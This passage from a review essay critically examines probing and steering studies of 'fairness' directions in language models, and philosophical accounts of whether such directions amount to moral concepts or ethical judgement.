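The vectors did poorly on ordinary text. Yu and colleagues used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, and compared the scores with those of non-moral posts. Across the seven models without chat training, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, with fairness in between; guessing gives 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to about 57% accuracy on two equally large groups. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose each model's best layer using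 the same posts. In three of the four Llama models, the fairness direction was reversed in some layers, so posts about fairness scored lower than non-moral ones, possibly because the vector comes from violations, while people on Reddit also praise fairness or demand it.

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the vectors consist of. These are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The researchers picked the ten features closest to each vector at every layer they sampled. GPT-5.1 then described the texts that activated those features most, and experts reviewed the descriptions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, two of the features assigned to fairness have descriptions that don't distinguish just decisions from unjust ones. One feature responds to the strength and quality of scientific evidence, and its sample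 text is advice about screening adults for obesity. The other responds to laws, policies and institutional decisions.

### From cheating to justice

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, found a fair-unfair direction in Llama 3.1 using sentence pairs written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The sentences in each pair open with the same neutral context, then one ends with a virtue and the other with a vice. The fairness vector is the mean last-token activation of the virtue sentences minus that of the vice sentences. The subtraction removes much of the shared topic and context.

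Vocabulary still differs within each pair, because Gemini had to build every pair around a word from a dictionary of moral terms, such as "justice" or "equality" for the virtue and "cheat" or "fraud" for the vice. The vector may therefore partly separate words that praise fairness from words that condemn its absence. One could test this by scoring sentences that contain no such words, like the earlier one about the manager who promoted his nephew.

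Some of the labels are also doubtful, and the researchers did not have people check them on a large scale. In one pair, the ending labeled unfair is "I supported inequality and argued for different pay." Different pay is unfair if fairness means equality, but it can be fair if the jobs or the effort differ.

To find out what their vectors meant, Hu and colleagues fed them back into the model and asked it for the most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle. The model named justice for both the fairness and authority vectors, and the duty to do good for the sanctity vector. Because Hu and colleagues had asked for a moral answer, these results are weak evidence that the fairness vector is specific to fairness.

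The researchers repeated the work in Chinese, with separate probes for fair and unfair sentences in each language. The Chinese probe for fair sentences worked better on English than the English one did on Chinese. Probes for unfair sentences transferred poorly in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that cheating means breaking rules in English but disturbing relationships in Chinese. A simpler explanation is that the datasets differed, since each language had its own dictionary and the sentences were not translations. The English sample of unfairness is about pay, while the Chinese sample describes someone who praises colleagues but belittles them behind their backs.

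The studies roughly agree that fairness is linked to authority inside language models, whereas Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care because both protect individuals. In 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Reblitz-Richardson's fairness direction was also slightly closer to authority (a cosine of 0.29, against 0.26 for care), and adding Hu and colleagues' fairness vector made a probe more likely to detect respect for authority. This may be because texts about fairness are often about judges, teachers, bosses and rules. If so, anyone building a fairness direction should test it on unfair orders and unjust laws, where fairness and authority conflict.

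### What steering adds to probing

A probe only reads a model's activations, while steering changes them to see whether the output changes too. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the model continue as usual. A positive α pushes towards one end of the direction and a negative α towards the other. If y is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a fair answer, then for a small push

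change in y ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the direction in which a small step raises y fastest.

This formula also shows how steering can appear to work even when fairness has no effect on the output. Suppose the vector labeled "fairness" is v = 0.6f + 0.8p, where f is fairness and p is pleasantness, two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the output depends only on pleasantness, with g = 2p, it changes by 1.6α, entirely because of the pleasantness component of v.

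Experimenters therefore need to compare the fairness vector v with other vectors of the same length, including at least a random one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with g is typically around 1/64, so it should have little effect, and a fairness vector with no greater effect has failed. A greater effect shows only that v overlaps with something the output depends on. A sentiment vector is a harder and more useful comparison for fairness.

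Hu and colleagues steered Llama's continuations of neutral openings, and GPT-5 judged whether each continuation was virtuous, vicious or neutral. These are the results for the fairness vector.

| Strength of steering | Virtuous | Vicious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 59% | 26% |
| −1 | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| 0 | 36% | 15% | 47% |
| +1 | 66% | 9% | 23% |
| +2 | 76% | 7% | 16% |

The effect is large and always in the expected direction. Virtuous responses reached 76% for fairness and 61% for loyalty, so the paper is wrong to say that they surpass 85% across foundations.

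In the sample continuations, the fairness vector may be changing the mood of the text as much as the fairness of the acts in it. After the opening "During the group project assignment," the model steered towards unfairness wrote that the narrator was angry because a partner hadn't done his share. The narrator does nothing unfair and has good reason to complain. Steered in the other direction, the model wrote a cheerful sentence about collaborating and giving valuable feedback. Hu and colleagues compare different strengths of the fairness vector, but they don't compare it with a sentiment vector.

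Yu and colleagues steered their 14 models while asking them to rate statements from a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. They limited each push to 20% of the typical length of the activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose and fell steadily with α. This result is less decisive because, for each combination, they had chosen the layer with the strongest response in the desired direction on that same questionnaire. In these results, they also test each vector only on its own scale and report no results for a random vector. If agreeing with the fairness statements always raises the fairness score, a vector that simply made the model choose higher numbers would also produce this pattern.

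The method used to read a model's answers needs its own check, as one of the 14 models shows. Before any steering, the chat version of Qwen3 30B scored 26% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, barely above guessing, while the untuned version scored 76%. Most likely, the researchers' method, which reads the probabilities of the answer letters, did not work on the chat version. If so, that version's questionnaire results are also hard to trust, because the researchers obtained them in a similar way.

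Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering carried over to other questionnaires about values and politics. They used a vector from authority to care in this test, so the results are only weak evidence about fairness.

Reblitz-Richardson ran two smaller causal checks. Adding a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about others, and the gap widened as more of the direction was added. Removing a foundation's direction also did the most damage to that foundation. Removal complements steering because it tests whether the model depends on a direction it already has, rather than whether it reacts to an added one. Neither check included a random direction for comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the causal evidence preliminary.

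### Steering what a model gives away

Researchers now also test steering with the dictator game, which supplied much of the evidence behind the five-factor vector. The game measures a decision about money rather than the tone of a sentence, so mood is less likely to explain the result.

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model play the game in different roles. The method extracts a vector for each feature of the set-up, such as the change from a male to a female player, or from one description of the game to another. These vectors overlap, so Ma removes what each has in common with the others. If a is a vector of length 1 for age and v the vector for gender, the part of gender that has nothing to do with age is

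v − (v · a) a

Adding the purified vectors to the activations substantially changed how features such as gender related to the model's decisions. These vectors represent who is playing and how the game is presented, rather than a topic or a fair-unfair distinction, and they affect the division of money only indirectly. Ma also stresses that being able to control a model's choices doesn't show that the model behaves like people in the same situation.

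*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a generosity vector from the dictator game and used it to steer a model in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return. Without steering, the model invested 16.4% of its money on average. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering away from it lowered it to 2.8%. The vector also raised contributions to a shared fund. This transfer is better evidence that the vector represents generosity than success in a single game would be, though an investor may also send more money out of trust or a taste for risk.

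Generosity also differs from fairness. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model with $100 to divide gave away $15 on average, and up to $55, more than half, when steered with a vector for altruism. Giving away all $100 would be very generous, but the split would be as unequal as keeping everything. A vector for fairness should move players towards an even split, making selfish ones give more and overly generous ones give less, at least when neither side has a stronger claim to the money. Adding the same vector every time tends to move both kinds of player in the same direction, so this method suits altruism better than fairness.

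### When steering fails

The formula for steering is reliable only for small changes to the activations. Larger changes can move them far from any that occurred in training. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, mild steering against altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in the same direction made it offer *more* money. At high strengths in either direction, the stated reasoning sometimes didn't match the final choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the share of loyal continuations rose from 58% to 69% at a strength of 1 but fell to 61% at 2, so testing only the strongest setting would have suggested that the loyalty vector barely worked.

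Strong steering can also damage other abilities. In the models Yu and colleagues tested, steering of up to 20% lowered scores on the knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points. At 40%, one Qwen model's score fell by 5.2 points. Scores usually fell less for chat models than for the versions without chat training.

The same method can work in one model and fail in a closely related one. Yu and colleagues expected their vector from authority to care to shift seven measures of values and politics in particular directions. All seven shifted as expected in the chat version of Mistral 7B, but none did in the version without chat training.

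A vector's label can also be misleading. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a "fairness" vector in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, but it concerns gender bias, not fair acts. They measured it by how often the output contained words such as "women" and "female", with a lower percentage counted as better. The vector lowered the percentage from 92% to 36% in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2, the model's own vector raised it from 44% to 50%, while vectors converted from two Llama models lowered it to 42% and 38%. All the published percentages for this measure are even numbers, which suggests 50 outputs per test. The rise in Qwen2 would then come from only three outputs.

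Averages can hide failures on individual inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for many concepts in 2024 and found that their effects varied widely between prompts. For some concepts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of prompts, even though the average effect was in the intended direction. Hu and colleagues' table shows that virtuous continuations rose from 36% to 76%, but it doesn't show whether some openings that had produced fair continuations now produced unfair ones.

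Joschka Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering vectors work more reliably when the difference vectors from the training pairs point in similar directions. If many difference vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of k, each has a cosine of about √k with their average, which is the steering vector. With k = 0.6 that cosine is 0.77, so the average represents most pairs well. With k = 0.1 it is 0.32, and the average poorly represents the difference between any particular fair sentence and its unfair partner. Builders can calculate k before steering the model. For fairness, it would be worth calculating it within and between groups of pairs about equal shares, earned rewards and deserved punishment, because a low value between groups would suggest that the model has no single direction covering all three.

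## Whether a working direction shows that a model holds ethical judgements

Suppose a direction passes every test described so far. It separates fair acts from unfair ones in new sentences, isn't affected by pleasant wording, still works when a sentence contains "not", and changes a model's output as expected when researchers add it to the activations. People could still disagree about what this shows. The direction might reflect which words tend to appear together, what people tend to approve of, a concept of fairness inside the model, or the model's own judgement of what is fair. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and needs stronger evidence.

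### What the direction might reflect

Embeddings are learned from patterns in text, so word association is the explanation that assumes the least. "Murdered" often appears near words of blame and "thanked" near words of praise, and a fairness score may reflect only these associations. This would explain the successes as well as mistakes such as the low score for "the man excused the visitor".

Izzidien and colleagues believe that language also records what people approve of, which they call a "pro-social bias". They argue that people in every culture would rather be helped than hurt, so ordinary writing praises helpful acts and condemns harmful ones. They wouldn't expect the same bias in a collection of fantasy novels about societies where eating elderly people is normal. Schramowski and colleagues interpret their moral direction similarly. They use "morality" in a descriptive sense, for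 the norms that people actually hold, and say they are not trying to show that models "understand" morality. Their best evidence is that the direction's scores closely match people's answers about the same acts.

Fitz makes the stronger claim that GPT models acquire an understanding of fairness during training. The graph in that paper can't support this, but Yu and colleagues have a better case for a similar claim. The moral directions they found exist even in models without chat training, and steering along them changes the models' questionnaire answers. They conclude that the models have an organised set of moral concepts and are not merely imitating moral language.

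The strongest claim is that the model judges acts, meaning that it weighs the facts, reaches a verdict and sticks to it. Some evidence for this is that chat models can answer moral questions and give reasons, and that steering can change how a model divides money as well as how it describes an act.

| What the direction reflects | What this predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations | The score changes when a word gives way to one with different associations | Correct scores when the same words combine differently, as in the four court sentences |
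| What people approve of | Models trained on the writing of societies with different norms give different scores | The same scores from both models, even where the norms differ |
| A concept of fairness | One direction works for wages, exam marks and punishments | A direction that works for wages but not for punishments |
| The model's judgement | The score fits the model's answers, reasons and choices | Answers that change with irrelevant details of the question |

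Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to irrelevant changes, even ones as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which came from questions of this kind, are unreliable. Newer models may be less sensitive, but anyone who claims that a model makes ethical judgements needs to check first whether such changes alter its answers.

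A language model trained only to predict words might still contain more than word associations. It might form a concept of fairness because the concept helps it predict what people will say about a verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a similar argument about belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, pointing out that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans also came to track the truth in some areas.

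How a direction scores unfamiliar cases therefore matters more than where it came from. One test would be a story with an invented word, such as "The chief gave every glim to the only villager who had dug up none." Nobody has written about glims, so the score can't depend on what people usually say about them.

### When a model represents fairness

On one long-standing view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on this view, language models face no special barrier to representing the world, and that probes are a natural way to test whether they do. But this standard is easy to meet, since smoke carries information about fire even if nobody sees it.

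Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A probe that works on new inputs is enough to show only that the first condition is met.

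Showing that the model uses information about fairness is harder. The ideal experiment removes that information from an activation, leaves everything else unchanged, and tests whether the model gets worse at its task. Removing one direction may not be enough, because later layers could still extract fairness in another way. Gonen and Goldberg, for example, could still recover gender after removing the gender direction. Harding therefore requires the removal to make every plausible probe less certain, and suggests counting only linear probes that are no larger than necessary as plausible. The removal can also take away too much. If fairness and pleasantness overlap in the activations, the model might get worse because it lost information about pleasantness.

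It matters that a representation can be wrong, because it should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Similarly, a chat model might advise a school to punish a pupil for reporting a cheat because its activations wrongly represent the report as unfair.

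It is hard to show that a fairness score is wrong. The low score for "the man excused the visitor" is a mistake if the direction represents fairness, but correct if the direction represents association with wrongdoing. The score alone is not enough to determine which one the direction represents, because that depends on how the model uses the information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding defines representation relative to a particular task, which makes the definition less useful for general explanations. The paper also drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. For fairness, though, it makes sense to start with one task at a time, because a direction that changes questionnaire answers may play no part in how the same model divides money.

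Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy and use roughly match Harding's requirements of information and use. Coherence means that rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result, so "The landlord cheated the tenant" and "The tenant was cheated by the landlord" should get nearly the same fairness score. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the activations works across topics.

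Accuracy alone can mislead. The earlier truth classifiers were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, even after the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences.

Adding negations is easy, but other confusions are harder to remove. On a test made of well-settled facts, "true" picks out mostly the same sentences as "true and believed by most Westerners". A researcher can at least look for truths that most Westerners don't believe. With fairness, the labels are people's opinions, so a probe can match them perfectly by predicting what the raters would say. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether the model has a concept of fairness or only a record of what people approve of. It might help to find cases in which raters change their minds after learning more or thinking longer, and check whether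 the score agrees with their first or later answers.

### What control tasks can rule out

A trained probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

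selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

To test whether a fairness probe is memorising verbs, a researcher could assign random labels by tossing a coin for each verb, so that every sentence with "killed" might count as fair and every sentence with "thanked" as unfair. If the probe scores 95% when trained on the real labels and 90% when trained on the random ones, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, and memorising verbs could explain most of its success. If no verb appears in both the training and the test sentences, accuracy on the random labels should fall to about 50%.

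*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because a word's random label never depends on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it would always get the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes the control unlike real language. In a fairness version, "killed" would get the same label whether the sentence was about killing a taxi driver or killing weeds.

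A more serious limit is that a probe can have high selectivity without detecting fairness. A probe that read only pleasantness would do well on the list of 200 sentences and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. The claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property is therefore too strong for fairness.

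*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that suits this problem better, measuring what an embedding adds to a baseline that the probe already has. For fairness, the baseline could be human ratings of pleasantness. If those ratings predict the fairness labels 80% of the time, and adding the embedding raises this to 90%, the embedding contributes 10 percentage points. That gain could still come from information about kindness or respect for rules, so a careful builder would add ratings of those to the baseline too.

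### How the directions measure up

| Requirement | Fair minus unfair | Fitted moral directions | Steered directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about fairness | Weak | Stronger, but mixed with pleasantness | Present, but weak in ordinary text |
| Use by the model | Doesn't apply to a finished embedding | Doesn't apply to a finished embedding | Some evidence |
| Errors about fairness itself | Unclear, since the score may be about blame | Unclear, since the score may be about approval | Unclear, since the effect may be on mood |
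| Success in new cases | Poor | Mixed, with trouble over negation | Varies by model and prompt |

Schramowski and colleagues used their moral direction to filter GPT-2's output. The direction came from Sentence-BERT, and a separate program applied it to GPT-2's candidate words. The experiment shows that people can use the direction, but this is not use by the model in Harding's sense.

Steering comes closer to showing that a model uses a direction, since its later layers respond to the change. To show use, researchers also need to know what the model should do with the information. This is easy for grammar, where changing "People" from plural to singular in the activations should make the model more likely to continue with "is". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth is harder to test, because a deceiver needs it as much as an honest speaker does. Fairness is hard to test for a similar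 reason, since a model writing dialogue for a swindler needs to recognise unfair bargains. Even clear proof that a model uses a fairness direction therefore wouldn't show that it favours fairness.

### Why neither failure nor success settles the question

The mathematics behind Harding's information requirement shows why one failed direction proves little. Let Z be the label, fair or unfair, and h the embedding. The information that h carries about Z is

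I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the embedding, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss L, which is high when the probe gives low probabilities to correct labels, can't be smaller than H(Z | h). Therefore

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the sentences are labelled fair, the label entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the embedding carries at least 0.7 bits of information about fairness. A probe that always answers "50% fair" has a loss of 1 bit, which shows only that the information is at least zero, so the embedding might still determine every label.

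When "fair" minus "unfair" fails, the subtraction may be the problem, because the five-factor vector did much better in the same encoder. Even if every straight direction failed, a curved boundary might work, as Luisto found when separating antonyms from synonyms. Repeated failures with varied, well-labelled examples would be better evidence that the information is missing, or at least too hard to extract to be useful.

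A probe's success doesn't establish that the model holds ethical judgements, because the same inequality holds whatever feature the probe relies on. If most fair acts in the data are pleasant, an embedding that encodes only pleasantness also carries information about fairness.

A study of moral dilemmas shows how easily researchers can read too much into a probe. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson used Claude to write 300 scenarios that set two moral foundations against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes distinguished the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94%. The directions for a dilemma's two foundations accounted for about 9% of the squared length of the dilemma's own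 direction, compared with 4% for mismatched foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension rather than a judgement that resolves it. The experiment can't show this, because the probes were trained only to separate dilemmas from neutral text, not to detect whether the model had already sided with the nurse. A better test would be to record which side the model goes on to favour and train a probe to predict that from its earlier activations.

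### Moral mimicry and moral competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance in chat models, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A news page from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, illustrates why the difference matters with the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Good answers to familiar cases would offer little reassurance if the model had merely copied them.

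*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further problems that Haas and colleagues raise: moral competence depends on many considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Both make a single fairness direction harder to interpret. One score can't show which considerations produced it, and a direction found while a model plays an egalitarian might not match one found while it plays a libertarian.

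Gabriel Simmons used the phrase "moral mimicry" in 2023 for models that tailor their moral justifications to a political identity. A model that does this could also have the structured directions and steering results that Yu and colleagues treat as evidence against mimicry. To imitate both a conservative and a liberal convincingly, a model probably needs to represent what each considers fair, so an organised concept of fairness would make it a better mimic. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that models have moral concepts much more than the claim that they have moral commitments.

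*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) looked for ethical commitments in 13 models by comparing their justifications with their choices. It classified the justifications by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, in which the highest stages appeal to social contracts and universal principles. Unlike people, all 13 models favoured the two highest stages. Some gave these justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage. The models' reasoning was also almost identical from one dilemma to the next. Such uniformity suggests a learned style of explanation, although consistency is usually evidence of a commitment.

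Better tests look at how a model reaches its answer. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for highlighting the morally important facts in advance, concentrating on verdicts, and seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. A fairness direction alone can't detect that information is missing, because it gives every sentence a score, however little information it contains. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) also criticises the focus on matching human judgements, and *MOREBENCH* (2025) evaluates the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

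Poor results on such tests also need careful interpretation. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a given moral principle to a situation. The models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task caused much of the poor performance.

Whether a model can be morally competent depends partly on the definition of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. No fairness direction could show otherwise, since a position in activation space isn't evidence of concern. A weaker definition, on which judging means responding reliably to the relevant reasons, is easier to test. Researchers could change a fact that matters, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and check whether the score,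 the verdict and the stated reason all change together. They could also change a detail that doesn't matter, such as the defendant's name, and check that all three stay the same.

### Whether averaged opinion has authority

A direction could predict exactly what people call fair and still be a poor guide to what is fair, because data about what people think can't by itself establish what they ought to think. Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised this problem in a 2022 critique of systems such as Delphi, which was trained on crowd workers' moral judgements and then used to judge new situations. A single label can also hide disagreement, as when 55 of 100 raters say that a boss may favour relatives when hiring and the practice is labelled "fair". An average score of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 would reflect the close split, but it wouldn't show who is right.

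Schramowski and colleagues largely accept this. They write that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and shouldn't give real advice. They also warn that BERT, which learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, may reflect one part of society. Its scores for "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend" were both close to neutral, but one was slightly higher.

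One reply is that many uses don't need moral authority. A historian who wants to know which acts a newspaper's readers considered fair needs a measure of their opinions, including their prejudices. Izzidien and colleagues aim to approximate people's perceptions of fairness, which fits that kind of work. The objection applies once somebody uses the score to decide how to treat people.

Another reply is that widespread agreement is at least some evidence that an act is wrong, since people with very different interests who all condemn it may well have noticed something wrong with it. But this argument works best when people form their opinions independently, and writers often repeat one another. The people an act harms may also have written very little of the text. If most of a society's writers share a prejudice, collecting more of their writing only gives a more precise measurement of that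 prejudice.

Izzidien and colleagues propose the golden rule as a remedy for prejudiced text. Even if writers praise hurting people because of their skin colour, nobody wants to be hurt for their own, so the answer to whether the perpetrator would want the same treatment should still be no. One strength of this proposal is that prejudiced writers have less reason to misdescribe how they want to be treated than to misdescribe what other people deserve.

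However, the remedy depends on how the text describes the act. A prejudiced writer may leave out harm and skin colour and write only that "the landlord chose tenants who would fit in". A model could reasonably answer yes if asked whether the landlord would like to live where he fits in. Deserved punishment causes the opposite error, making a fair act look unfair, as with the arrested hacker earlier. Kant objected in the eighteenth century that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue against the judge.

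A defender could answer that the judge should imagine having committed the crime, or the landlord being the rejected tenant. This improves the test, but someone must still decide which facts about the other person matter and which of their wishes count. We already need a view about fairness to explain why the criminal's wish to go free shouldn't prevent a just sentence, while the tenant's wish for an equal chance should affect the landlord's choice.

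The golden rule is therefore more promising as a check for prejudice than as a definition of fairness. Izzidien and colleagues describe it as further work. To test whether it helps, a builder could run a small experiment using pairs of sentences that differ only in the victim's ethnic group, and compare how much the fairness score and the golden-rule answer change within each pair. If the golden-rule answer changes just as much, the prejudice has affected both measures.
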